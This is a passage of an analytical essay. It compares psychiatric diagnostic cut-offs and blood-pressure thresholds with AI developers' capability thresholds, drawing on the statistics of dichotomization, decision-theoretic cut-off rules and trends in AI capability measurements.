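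Doctors can use evidence to argue about where to draw this line, even though a line that can move this far is clearly not a natural boundary. HCPLive reports an estimate that meeting the new guideline in full would prevent 610,000 major cardiovascular events and 334,000 deaths a year in the United States. Full success is unlikely, so the real benefit would be smaller. A critic who preferred 140/90 could dispute the estimate or weigh it against the side effects and cost of more treatment. Aftab contrasts hypertension thresholds, which serve to manage cardiovascular risk, with DSM thresholds, which don't clearly optimise anything.

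The guideline also separated diagnosis from drug treatment. The share of adults with hypertension rose by almost 14 percentage points, but the share for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%. The guideline advised most of the newly diagnosed to change their diet and habits, and recommended drugs mainly to those who already had heart disease or a high risk of it. OpenAI's framework does not separate classification from safeguards in this way, so moving its High threshold would also change which models need the High safeguards.

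Doctors also had the advantage of recorded blood pressure readings when the cut-off for hypertension moved. They could reclassify a patient with a reading of 134/84 as hypertensive without a new test. If psychiatrists lowered the cut-off for depression to four symptoms, they could not tell from a record of only "no depression" whether the patient met the new cut-off.

### Weak science or the wrong format?

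In *Categories vs Dimensions* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo argue that the DSM's problem is weak science, not its use of categories. (Ghaemi lectures at Harvard and works for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb.) Some medical conditions are categories, such as Down syndrome, and others are dimensions, such as high cholesterol. Only research can show whether a given psychiatric condition is a category or a dimension.

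Ghaemi and Ruffalo propose to judge whether two conditions are separate diseases by how far they overlap. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder share about a third of the genes associated with them. All patients with schizophrenia have psychosis, while roughly half of patients with bipolar disorder never do. Most features of the two conditions therefore differ, and Ghaemi and Ruffalo conclude that they are two diseases with a blurred border. They accept that personality traits are dimensional but would keep borderline and antisocial personality disorder as categories.

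They are right that the question is empirical and that a category can have a fuzzy border. But the overlap test compares one disorder with another, while the main complaint about cut-offs is about the border between disorder and health. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder could be quite distinct from each other even if each shaded gradually into health.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo also call both conditions categorical partly because they consider them almost entirely genetic. But a strongly genetic trait can still be dimensional, as height is on their own list. Genetic risk for schizophrenia is also a matter of degree, spread over thousands of variants. Aftab quotes the DSM committee's finding that people in the top tenth for this risk have 2.3 times higher odds of the diagnosis, which falls far short of making them a separate class.

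The taxometric evidence that Haslam and colleagues collected clearly favours a dimensional view of borderline personality disorder. Ruffalo also wrote the clinicians' guide with Aftab and Frances, in which they find no convincing evidence yet of discrete categories anywhere in mental illness. Better science might still establish a few categories, most plausibly among the most severe illnesses, but it might equally well confirm that there are none in depression.

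### What happened when degrees came in

Psychiatrists have tried several times to make official diagnosis a matter of degree. For DSM-5, published in 2013, a working group designed a dimensional model of personality disorders. Clinicians rate the impairment in a patient's personality functioning from 0 to 4, then describe the patient's troublesome traits. Even this model has a cut-off, because a diagnosis requires at least moderate impairment, and it keeps six named disorders. The American Psychiatric Association left the ten older categories in the main text and put the new model in Section III, which is for emerging measures.

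Section III also includes a World Health Organization questionnaire on disability and general scales for symptoms such as anxiety. The committee now planning the next edition admits that many readers thought the symptom scales were optional. It also says that placing the disability questionnaire in Section III "sent an unintended message" that the questionnaire wasn't ready for routine use.

The World Health Organization went further in the eleventh edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11). It replaced most of the separate personality disorders with a single diagnosis, which clinicians grade as mild, moderate or severe. They can add descriptions of the patient's traits or note a borderline pattern. A level below mild, called personality difficulty, does not count as a disorder. Clinicians can therefore record much more than whether a disorder is present, but the line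 between difficulty and mild disorder still determines whether the patient has a diagnosis. The United States has not yet adopted ICD-11.

Dividing a scale into levels can make clinicians agree less. Brown and Barlow (2005) report that clinicians rated the severity of depression reliably on a continuous scale, with a correlation of 0.74. When clinicians used DSM-IV's severity categories instead, agreement was only about 0.30. These are different statistics, so they can't be compared exactly. The ICD-11 levels have their own definitions and might produce better agreement.

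Brown and Barlow also note that when two clinicians disagree about a diagnosis of depression or generalised anxiety disorder, they often see the same clinically significant problems, but one withholds the formal diagnosis because the patient reported too few symptoms or too short a duration. This supports the suspicion that much of the disagreement over such diagnoses comes from patients near the cut-off.

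The most thoroughly dimensional alternative is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP). Researchers built it from statistics on which symptoms occur together. They group symptoms into syndromes, syndromes into broader dimensions such as distress and fear, and those into still broader ones, with a single general tendency to mental illness at the top. A patient therefore gets several scores. Ghaemi and Ruffalo object, with some justification, that HiTOP depends almost entirely on symptoms and largely neglects genetics, biological markers and the course of an illness.

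In research summarised by Aftab, Frances and colleagues, psychologists found a simplified version of HiTOP acceptable and in some ways better than the DSM for patients with several diagnoses. It is unclear whether psychiatrists and family doctors would agree. A detailed profile doesn't suit a short appointment or an emergency room. HiTOP also does not yet distinguish ordinary depression from bipolar depression, although doctors treat them differently.

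Some of HiTOP's supporters are cautious too. Robert Krueger, one of the three researchers who called for an end to binary diagnosis, also co-wrote the paper in which McGorry and colleagues say that neither HiTOP nor its main rivals are yet fit for purpose. One of those rivals, clinical staging, grades an illness by how far it has progressed, from no symptoms to severe and persistent illness. McGorry and colleagues describe all these schemes as blends of categories and dimensions.

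Scales that enter practice thus tend to be divided into levels again. Blood pressure, for example, now has an "elevated" class just below hypertension, which covers a further 12% of American adults according to MDedge. Aftab, Frances and colleagues expect the same in psychiatry, and say that dimensional systems aim to find better clinical cut-offs, not to get rid of categories. This is some way from what Lahey and colleagues wanted, but it would still be an improvement, because four levels preserve more information than two, and a clinician who keeps the underlying score loses none of it.

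The American Psychiatric Association's latest plans follow the same pattern. In January 2026 it published a roadmap for the next DSM, which it proposes to rename the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. An assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many conditions (*APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM*, 2026). In *The Future of DSM*, Aftab describes an example from the paper by Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026), in which a patient receives three diagnoses, for prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress and alcohol use. Each has a severity rating, and the clinician records anxiety separately. A clinician with limited information could diagnose just a broad category, such as psychosis.

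The manual would therefore keep present-or-absent diagnoses and add degrees to them. The committee's reason is that clinical decisions involve "categorical choices among a set of finite options". A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) complains that the plans largely ignore whether the diagnoses are valid. The manual would also become an online document that the Association can update often, but WBHM (2026), an Alabama public radio station, reported that there was no strict timetable. In May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) was still inviting psychiatrists to give feedback on the framework.

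Aftab thinks the committee's idea of a dimension is underdeveloped, and he cites a distinction between three meanings of the word. In the loosest, a dimension is any total that varies by degree, such as a count of depressive symptoms. A stricter meaning requires the symptoms to go together statistically, so that the total measures one thing. The strictest also requires that thing to be distinguishable from related ones, as distress is from fear in HiTOP. Aftab thinks the DSM currently uses only the loosest meaning.

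## How much does a cut-off throw away?

A clinician who records only "no depression" for a patient with four symptoms discards the symptom count, and a developer that publishes only whether a model crossed a threshold discards similar detail. How much this matters depends on how the record is later used. A researcher may want to make predictions from it, while a developer wants to decide which safeguards to add, which usually takes less detail. Both calculations are short, but nobody has measured the quantities required for AI models, so the figures for models here are illustrative.

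### Splitting a scale in two

Suppose people's scores on a test follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and have a correlation of r with some outcome, such as days off work. A researcher then replaces each score with 1 if it is above a cut-off and 0 if it is below. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, shows that the correlation shrinks from r to e × r, where

e = φ(z) / √(q(1 − q)).

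Here z is the distance from the average to the cut-off in standard deviations, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point, and q is the share of people above the cut-off. The formula gives the correlation between the score and the class, coded as 1 or 0. If the scores are in standard deviations, their covariance with the 1s and 0s is φ(z). Dividing this by the standard deviation of the 1s and 0s, √(q(1 − q)), gives the correlation. If the outcome rises with the score in a straight line, its correlation with the class is its correlation with the score, r, multiplied by that figure.

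With a cut-off at the average, φ(z) is 0.399 and q is 0.5, so e is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.798. Researchers usually square a correlation to get the explained variance, the share of the differences in the outcome that go with differences in the score. Since 0.798² is 0.637, a split in the middle keeps 64% of the explained variance. A cut-off that marks off the top tenth keeps 34%, and one at the top hundredth keeps 7%. An extreme cut-off loses more because it puts nearly everybody in one class and treats them all as the same.

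Cohen also expresses the loss in participants. If the true correlation is 0.30, a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting it. A split in the middle lowers the chance to 57%, the same as in a study of 50 people that keeps the original scores. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, put the loss from such a split at about a third of the data. Splitting the outcome as well increases the loss. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, calculate that a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.32 when one variable is split in the middle and to 0.26 when both are.

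Real data are never exactly normal, and Cohen expects the true multipliers to be up to 15% higher than the formula gives. Altman and Royston describe a study of patients with a liver disease in which the level of bilirubin in the blood explained 31% more of the variation when the researchers kept it continuous than when they split it in the middle. The formula predicts 57% more. The formula fits psychiatric measures better. It predicts that a continuous score will have 25% higher validity than a score split in the middle and 51% higher than one split one standard deviation from the middle. Markon and colleagues found 37%, which lies between the two.

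### "The scale was too crude anyway"

Cohen points out that splitting a crude scale into high and low leaves the original errors in place and adds new ones, because each class lumps together people who really differ. Yet people who split a scale often justify it by saying that the scale is too rough to reliably show more than whether a person is high or low. A developer could easily say the same of its biology tests.

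MacCallum and colleagues checked this with simulated scores for 10,000 people. The scores had a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of their variation reflected real differences and the rest was noise. After they split the scores in the middle, reliability fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined a person's true score. In samples of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.30, the split raised the observed correlation about a quarter of the time by chance, which they say is why researchers sometimes believe that a split has helped.

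MacCallum and colleagues accept a split in two cases. One is when taxometric tests have shown that there are two real classes and where the boundary lies. The other is when a large group scores exactly zero, as non-smokers do on a count of cigarettes. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (Streiner, 2002) warns psychiatrists against splitting scores, but also allows it when the relation between score and outcome is not a straight line. Cohen disagrees, as do MacCallum and colleagues, because a researcher who has the scores can fit a curve to them.

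Streiner's exception would apply to AI if the danger from a model jumped exactly at the capability threshold and was flat on either side. The verdict would then be as informative about the danger as the score. But discovering that the danger jumps there requires comparing scores with outcomes on both sides of the threshold, which is impossible if only the verdicts are kept.

### Where an extra tier helps

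Altman and Royston note that with four or five groups the loss can be quite small. If a normally distributed score is split into groups of equal size and each group is represented by its average score, two groups keep 64% of the explained variance, three keep 79%, four keep 86% and five keep 90%.

Capability thresholds, however, are not meant to create classes of equal size. Suppose a tenth of models were above a developer's first threshold and a hundredth were above its second. The first threshold alone would keep 34% of the explained variance. Adding the second would raise this only to 35%, because it separates so few models from the rest. Adding a lower threshold in the middle of the distribution instead would raise it to 75%.

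A tier below the main threshold can therefore be much more informative than a tier above it, even if the upper one matters more for safety. This favours Google DeepMind's decision to add lower levels over OpenAI's decision to drop them. But a lower tier is informative only if it divides the models. If Mowshowitz was right that any decent model was already at least Medium, nearly every new model fell on the same side of the line between Low and Medium, and OpenAI lost little information by removing it.

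### Wrong verdicts near the line

So far the cut-off has sorted every score correctly, but a test score contains chance error, because a different set of questions would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this error. If a model's true score is d points above the line and the standard error is SE, the probability that it scores below the line is Φ(−d/SE), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x.

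Suppose a test's standard error is 2 points. A model whose true score is 1 point above the cut-off will score below it 31% of the time, because Φ(−0.5) = 0.31. For a model 4 points above, this happens only 2% of the time. The test can therefore classify most models reliably and still be nearly useless for the few close to the cut-off.

Manufacturers have the same problem. Many approve a supplier only if its "process capability index" is at least 1.33. The index is the distance from the average part to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations, and inspectors typically estimate it from 20 to 50 parts. In *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, Jiang and Yang (2026) calculated how often another sample would change the decision. By their formula, a process with a true index of 1.43, which is above the cut-off, fails about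 30% of the time if inspectors measure 30 parts. When Jiang and Yang resampled data on 880 measured features of real products, they found that decisions near 1.33 were often unstable.

They also proved that if the true index is exactly on the line, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. A larger sample narrows the band of doubtful cases, but only in proportion to the square root of the sample size. In the AI test example, a developer would need four times as many questions to cut the standard error from 2 points to 1. The model 1 point above the line would then score below it 16% of the time instead of 31%.

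More questions don't help with errors that all go in the same direction. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, so suppose the test understates every model by 2 points. The model 1 point above the line would then score below it 69% of the time. With sixteen times as many questions, the standard error would fall to half a point and the model would score below the line 98% of the time, so the developer would be wrong more often but more confident in the result.

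A developer can allow for chance error by requiring a margin. Suppose it wants a model exactly on the threshold to have no more than a 5% chance of passing as safe. If the standard error is 2 points, the developer should conclude that a model is below the threshold only if it scores at least 3.3 points below it (1.645 × 2). Many models that are in fact below the threshold will then fail to pass. A model truly 2 points below would miss the required margin 74% of the time.

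### When a cut-off is the best rule

Whether to add a safeguard can be a yes-or-no question even if the danger is a matter of degree. Suppose a model will cause harm of size H with probability p, and a safeguard costing C would prevent all of it. Without the safeguard, the expected harm is pH. With it, the developer pays C whatever happens. The developer should add the safeguard if pH is greater than C, that is, if

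p > C/H.

This rule sets a cut-off on a continuous scale by comparing the losses from acting with the losses from not acting. The cut-off can therefore be in the right or wrong place, even though nothing special happens to the model at C/H.

Meteorologists have used this reasoning since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, cites an estimate that gritting a road in winter costs 12.5% of the loss from leaving it icy. A road authority with those costs should grit whenever the probability of ice is above 12.5%. For orchard owners, precautions cost only 2% to 5% of the potential crop loss, so they should act on much smaller risks.

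In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two cut-offs on the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the first, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the second, treat at once. Between them, the doctor should do another test first. The width of this middle zone depends on how reliable and how risky the test is. OpenAI's committee has a similar middle option when it orders a deep dive.

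Few treatments or safeguards remove all of the harm. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for a treatment that prevents only part of it. In the terms used above, if a safeguard removes a fraction f of the harm, the developer should add it when p is greater than C/(fH), so a less effective safeguard needs a greater danger to justify it.

The rule also implies that mistakes near a well-placed cut-off add little expected loss. At p = C/H, acting and not acting have the same expected loss, and just above it the difference is small. Models near the cut-off are the most likely to be misclassified, but misclassifying them does the least damage. This weakens the complaint that clinicians can't agree about patients on the border of a diagnosis, at least where the diagnosis determines only treatment. It weakens the complaint less where an insurer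 or a court has attached large consequences to the label.

A badly placed cut-off is more serious. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* gives the example of two intensive care scoring systems that both set a threshold of 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a marker of kidney function. Round numbers are easy to remember, but if the best cut-off for treatment is somewhere else, every patient whose level falls between the two cut-offs gets the wrong treatment, however accurate the measurement.

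### Safeguards that come in degrees

The yes-or-no rule assumes that there is one safeguard, which the developer either adds or leaves out. Suppose instead that the developer can choose any level of protection, s. Each unit costs c, and s units cut the expected harm by the factor e^(−ks), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and k measures how effective each unit is. If k = 1, the first unit removes 63% of the harm, the second removes 63% of what is left, and so on. The total cost is

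cs + pHe^(−ks).

The developer should go on adding protection until the next small amount costs as much as the harm it prevents. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = kpHe^(−ks), and solving for s gives

s = (1/k) ln(kpH/c).

If p is below c/(kH), the result is negative and the best level is zero. So even a graded response has a cut-off below which the developer should do nothing.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses the same exponential shape to model how spending reduces the risk of human extinction. Part of the risk remains however much society spends, and his baseline assumes that spending can remove only half. He too finds cases where the best amount to spend is zero, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Both models assume the exponential shape, which makes sense if every extra layer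 of protection stops the same share of what got through the earlier ones.

Suppose a developer can choose only s = 0 or s = 2, and let H = 100 and k = c = 1. Two units of protection cost 2 and remove 86.5% of the harm, so the cut-off under the rule for partial safeguards is 2 / 86.5, or p = 2.3%. The table shows how much the developer loses by comparing total cost, which is the cost of protection plus the expected harm that remains.

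| Probability of harm (p) | Best level (s) | Total cost at the best level | Total cost at s = 0 | Total cost at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| 0.023 | 0.83 | 1.83 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 0.05 | 1.61 | 2.61 | 5.00 | 2.68 |
| 0.20 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 4.71 |

The two-level scheme loses nothing at a probability of 1%, because the best response is to do nothing. At 5% it loses 0.07, less than 3% of the total, because two units are close to the ideal 1.61. At 20% it loses 0.71, or 15% of the total, because the developer would like to add a third unit but can't. At the cut-off of 2.3%, it loses about a fifth of the total, because the ideal response lies between the two available levels and both are equally bad.

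Gradation thus helps for models near the cut-off and for those far above it, and it doesn't need to be very fine. A developer that could choose among 0, 1, 2 and 3 units would come within 0.07 of the lowest possible cost in every row of the table. Altman and Royston similarly point out that four or five groups preserve most of the information in a scale.

Some safeguards may not come in degrees. Half a security programme might provide much less than half the benefit of the whole if attackers exploit the gaps. In that case the exponential curve is wrong, and a choice between nothing and the full programme could be best.

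### Keeping the number

A developer can act on a cut-off and still keep the score. Altman and Royston accept that labels such as "hypertensive" are helpful in clinical practice, and object only to using them in place of the measurements when analysing data.

Discarding the score would do no harm if only one decision depended on the verdict and its cut-off never moved. But people with different costs need different cut-offs. Richardson tested this on forecasts, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. A yes-or-no forecast was useful only to people whose ratio of cost to loss was between about 0.2 and 0.6. Forecast probabilities helped everybody more, since each person could act at the probability that suited them. Part of this gain came from the better forecasting system behind the probabilities. But when Richardson converted the same probabilities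 into yes-or-no forecasts, using a single cut-off of 20%, 50% or 80%, each version served some people well and others badly.

Wilks, of Cornell University, argues that probabilities are essential for separating the forecaster's job from the decision-maker's. A forecaster who gives a yes-or-no forecast has already chosen how much risk is too much, usually without knowing what the user stands to lose. AI developers also have several decisions to make about each model. A filter on dangerous requests may disrupt so little that even a very low probability of harm justifies it, while halting development needs a much higher one.

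The right cut-off can also move. Suppose that the two units of protection in the table had once cost 8.65 instead of 2. The correct cut-off would then have been 10%, and the developer would rightly have left a model at 5% unprotected. Once the cost falls to 2, the correct cut-off falls to 2.3%. A developer that kept its 5% estimate can see that the model now needs protection, but one that kept only the verdict "not crossed" may leave it unprotected, at a total cost of 5.00 instead of 2.68.

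That loss of 2.32 is three times the two-level scheme's loss of 0.78 across all three models at 1%, 5% and 20%. The ratio depends on the invented numbers. If the group included a model at 50%, the developer would lose more by lacking higher levels than by discarding the estimate. But it could not choose among higher levels without an estimate of how dangerous the model was, so it would have to keep the estimate to fix either problem. Most of the avoidable loss therefore comes from discarding the estimate, and much less from acting on a cut-off.

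Reporting both a score and a category is easy in principle. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* notes that an algorithm predicting major depression could give the clinician the patient's risk score as well as, or instead of, a positive or negative result, which leaves the clinician more room to decide. Richardson's rule is harder to apply to AI models because it works only if the probabilities are reliable, so that rain falls on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A model's score of 79% on a biology test is not a probability of harm, and a developer would have to estimate that probability from the score before calculating where any cut-off should be.

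## Do dangerous capabilities grow smoothly or in steps?

A capability threshold would mark a natural boundary if models on either side of it differed in kind, as people with and without a distinct disease do. Taxometric researchers looked for such boundaries in patients' symptoms and mostly found none. No published study seems to apply their tests to AI models. But several organisations track models' capabilities, and a boundary should show up in their data, such as in a gap between weaker and stronger models or a sudden jump from one generation to the next.

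### Steady growth at a changing pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. By December 2025, the research group Epoch AI had given more than 100 models scores between 100 and 154. The largest gap between consecutive scores is 2.6 points, less than the uncertainty in almost any single score. There is therefore no obvious place in the scores to divide the models, but this doesn't rule out a taxon, because two real classes can overlap without leaving a gap.

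The best score rose from 132 in May 2024 to 154 in November 2025, or about 15 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the pace of growth nearly doubled in April 2024.

METR uses a more concrete measure, the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software, to establish how long each one takes. METR then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

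Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time has shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was down to about 110 days by November 2026. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps in 2025, even though developers had by then trained several models at a much larger scale than GPT-4.

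The news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's own capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

Growth can speed up without a jump. A steeper trend brings the next threshold closer in time, but it doesn't create a boundary there.

These trends come largely from programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes it easier for developers to train models. A fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. None of the four measures covers a model's ability to help with biological weapons,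 which could grow at a different pace or less evenly.

Even in software, the numbers depend on the kind of work. The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured in their own research. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the projections. A developer that relied on benchmarks could therefore expect a model to cross a threshold long before it could do the real work. Both measures could still be rising smoothly, however.

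### Possible jumps

In a trivial sense, models improve in steps because companies release them only every so often. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 7 points higher in March 2023 than GPT-3.5 had a year earlier, and the best score then rose by less than 1 point over the following year. Large steps make it easier to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, since fewer models fall close to it. They also give developers less warning, because a new model may be well past a threshold that the previous one was far below.

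The best evidence for a deeper kind of jump comes from reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On the three accelerating measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

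That looks like a one-off jump followed by faster growth. But several curves that steepen gradually also predicted each measure well, so the data don't show whether there was a break. Developers also changed several things within a few months, including how much computation a model uses per answer, so it is hard to say what caused the change.

Jumps between individual models are even harder to confirm. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the newer model's would have been about 8 hours. But METR had few tasks long enough to test that model properly, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that includes both almost no improvement and a huge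 jump.

Anthropic's Mythos models, which are larger than its Opus models, may have brought another jump. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's index, which is similar to Epoch AI's, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph and suggested that Mythos brought a substantial jump, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. On this reading, METR's analysis rules out a jump alone but not a jump combined with faster growth.

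One forum user's redrawn graph is weak evidence, and outsiders can't get much better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

### What became of "emergent" abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring produced many of these jumps. If a sum counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at single digits will score almost nothing for a long time and then improve quickly, whereas partial credit would show the same progress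 as smooth.

Since then, researchers have relied more on measures that pool many tasks, such as Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons. Pooling hides abrupt changes on single tasks. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If models often switch from failing a task to passing it within a generation or two, an average over a hundred tasks could still rise smoothly, because those switches happen at different times. A weapons threshold depends on far fewer tasks, so a smooth index is only weak evidence that a model will approach the threshold gradually.

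The choice of scale still affects what looks like a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A sudden rise through the first range would look dramatic on METR's chart but require little improvement.

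All-or-nothing scoring can be right for a safety threshold, even though Schaeffer and colleagues had a good point about its flaws as a measure of skill. Partial success often causes no harm, since a weapon that is nine-tenths finished, for example, may hurt nobody.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task needs n steps, a model (or a person it is helping) completes each with probability r, and one failure ruins the whole attempt. If failures are independent, the chance of success is

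P = rⁿ.

A ten-step task succeeds 11% of the time when each step is 80% reliable, 35% at 90%, 60% at 95% and 90% at 99%. For small changes, a 1% relative improvement in per-step reliability produces about an n% relative improvement in the success rate, where n is the number of steps, so success rises more sharply on longer tasks. With fifty steps, the success rate is only 0.5% at 90% reliability but 61% at 99%.

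This curve is steep but has no break, so it gives the threshold no natural boundary. Its steepness does make the exact placement less arbitrary. A developer willing to tolerate a 20% chance of success on the ten-step task would set the threshold at 85% reliability, while one willing to tolerate 30% would set it at 89%. People who disagree widely about acceptable risk may therefore agree fairly closely on where the threshold belongs. But small errors in measuring reliability become large errors in estimating harm. If a developer measures a model's reliability at 85% when it is really 89%, the model's chance of success is 31% rather than the 20% the developer expects.

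Recovering from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. If a model that completes 80% of steps can notice each failure and try again once, it gets past 96% of them, since 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Its chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%, even though its first attempts are no better. Similarly, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Mistakes are easier to recover from in software than in a laboratory, because a failed program usually produces an error message, while a novice running an experiment may not know which step went wrong.

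Failures are often not independent either, as GPT-5's results suggest. Suppose nine steps each succeed 95% of the time but the tenth, perhaps obtaining a controlled material, succeeds only 20% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 13% of the time. Removing that obstacle, so that the tenth step also reaches 95%, would raise overall success to 60%. Perfecting the other nine steps instead would raise it only to 20%. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) makes the related point that information alone may not be enough for someone who lacks a laboratory or dangerous materials. A step change in harm is most plausible where a model, or a new tool connected to it, removes the last such obstacle.

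Some developers include reliability in their thresholds. In the Forum's comparison, Amazon's threshold depends on whether a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, and one of Meta's depends on whether people with little skill can "consistently execute" complex laboratory procedures, but neither phrase gives a percentage.

### Work without human guidance

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology seems to describe a change in kind. A model can reach it by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention", once someone connects it to the right equipment. A person either has to step in or doesn't, so this sounds like a boundary OpenAI found rather than had to choose.

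In practice, models gradually come to need less help. In March 2026, AI agents at OpenAI finished 23% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and by October, 46%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The share also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI would still have to decide which tasks a model must finish alone, and how often, to count as working without people.

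Although the human share of the work shrinks smoothly, there is reason to expect its final drop to zero to have a different kind of effect. If people must do a share h of the work, each person can get 1/h times as much done as they could alone. Reducing the human share from 50% to 25% doubles the output per person, and so does reducing it from 2% to 1%. When it falls from 1% to zero, human labor no longer limits output, which depends instead on how many copies of the model someone can afford to run.

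This argument supports a threshold at complete automation rather than earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an automated "research intern", an intermediate stage that the company says it has reached. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but expects that system to work under human supervision too. Both are useful milestones on a continuum, but neither removes people completely, which is the change that matters for this argument.

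### Why the lines are where they are

If most dangerous abilities have no natural boundary, developers need another reason to set a threshold at a particular level. They generally start with a harm and work back to the level of ability that would enable it. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds of six member companies and found that they centre on help for people with limited scientific expertise. This focus is sensible because there are far more people with basic training than experts.

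Developers must judge how much help is significant, and they also measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic at that time used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon uses whatever is publicly available now. The same model could therefore provide significant help by OpenAI's standard and very little by Amazon's.

The choice of baseline matters especially when growth is smooth. If the baseline includes the latest public AI models, each new model may provide only slightly more help than the last, and a developer could release a long series of them without finding a significant increase. The Forum warns that moving the baseline this way could hide dangerous growth in absolute ability. Fixing the baseline at a particular year avoids this, though the Forum thinks that may be too inflexible in the long run as other risks and resources change.

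Developers publish little about why they set a capability threshold at a particular level. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with the European Union's code of practice, which asks companies to justify their thresholds. The Institute quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic kept a list of weapons capabilities that would lead it to add protections, but shared it only with selected organisations. Withholding the list may be prudent, because it could help attackers, but the public can't judge where the threshold is without it. The Institute found no explanation of how OpenAI defined its thresholds, and found that Google DeepMind referred only to "ongoing analysis".

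xAI is the exception, with numerical limits. One is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limit mainly tests whether the model refuses, so a very capable model with good safeguards could meet it. Like the five symptoms required for depression, 1 in 20 is also a round number that could easily have been something else.

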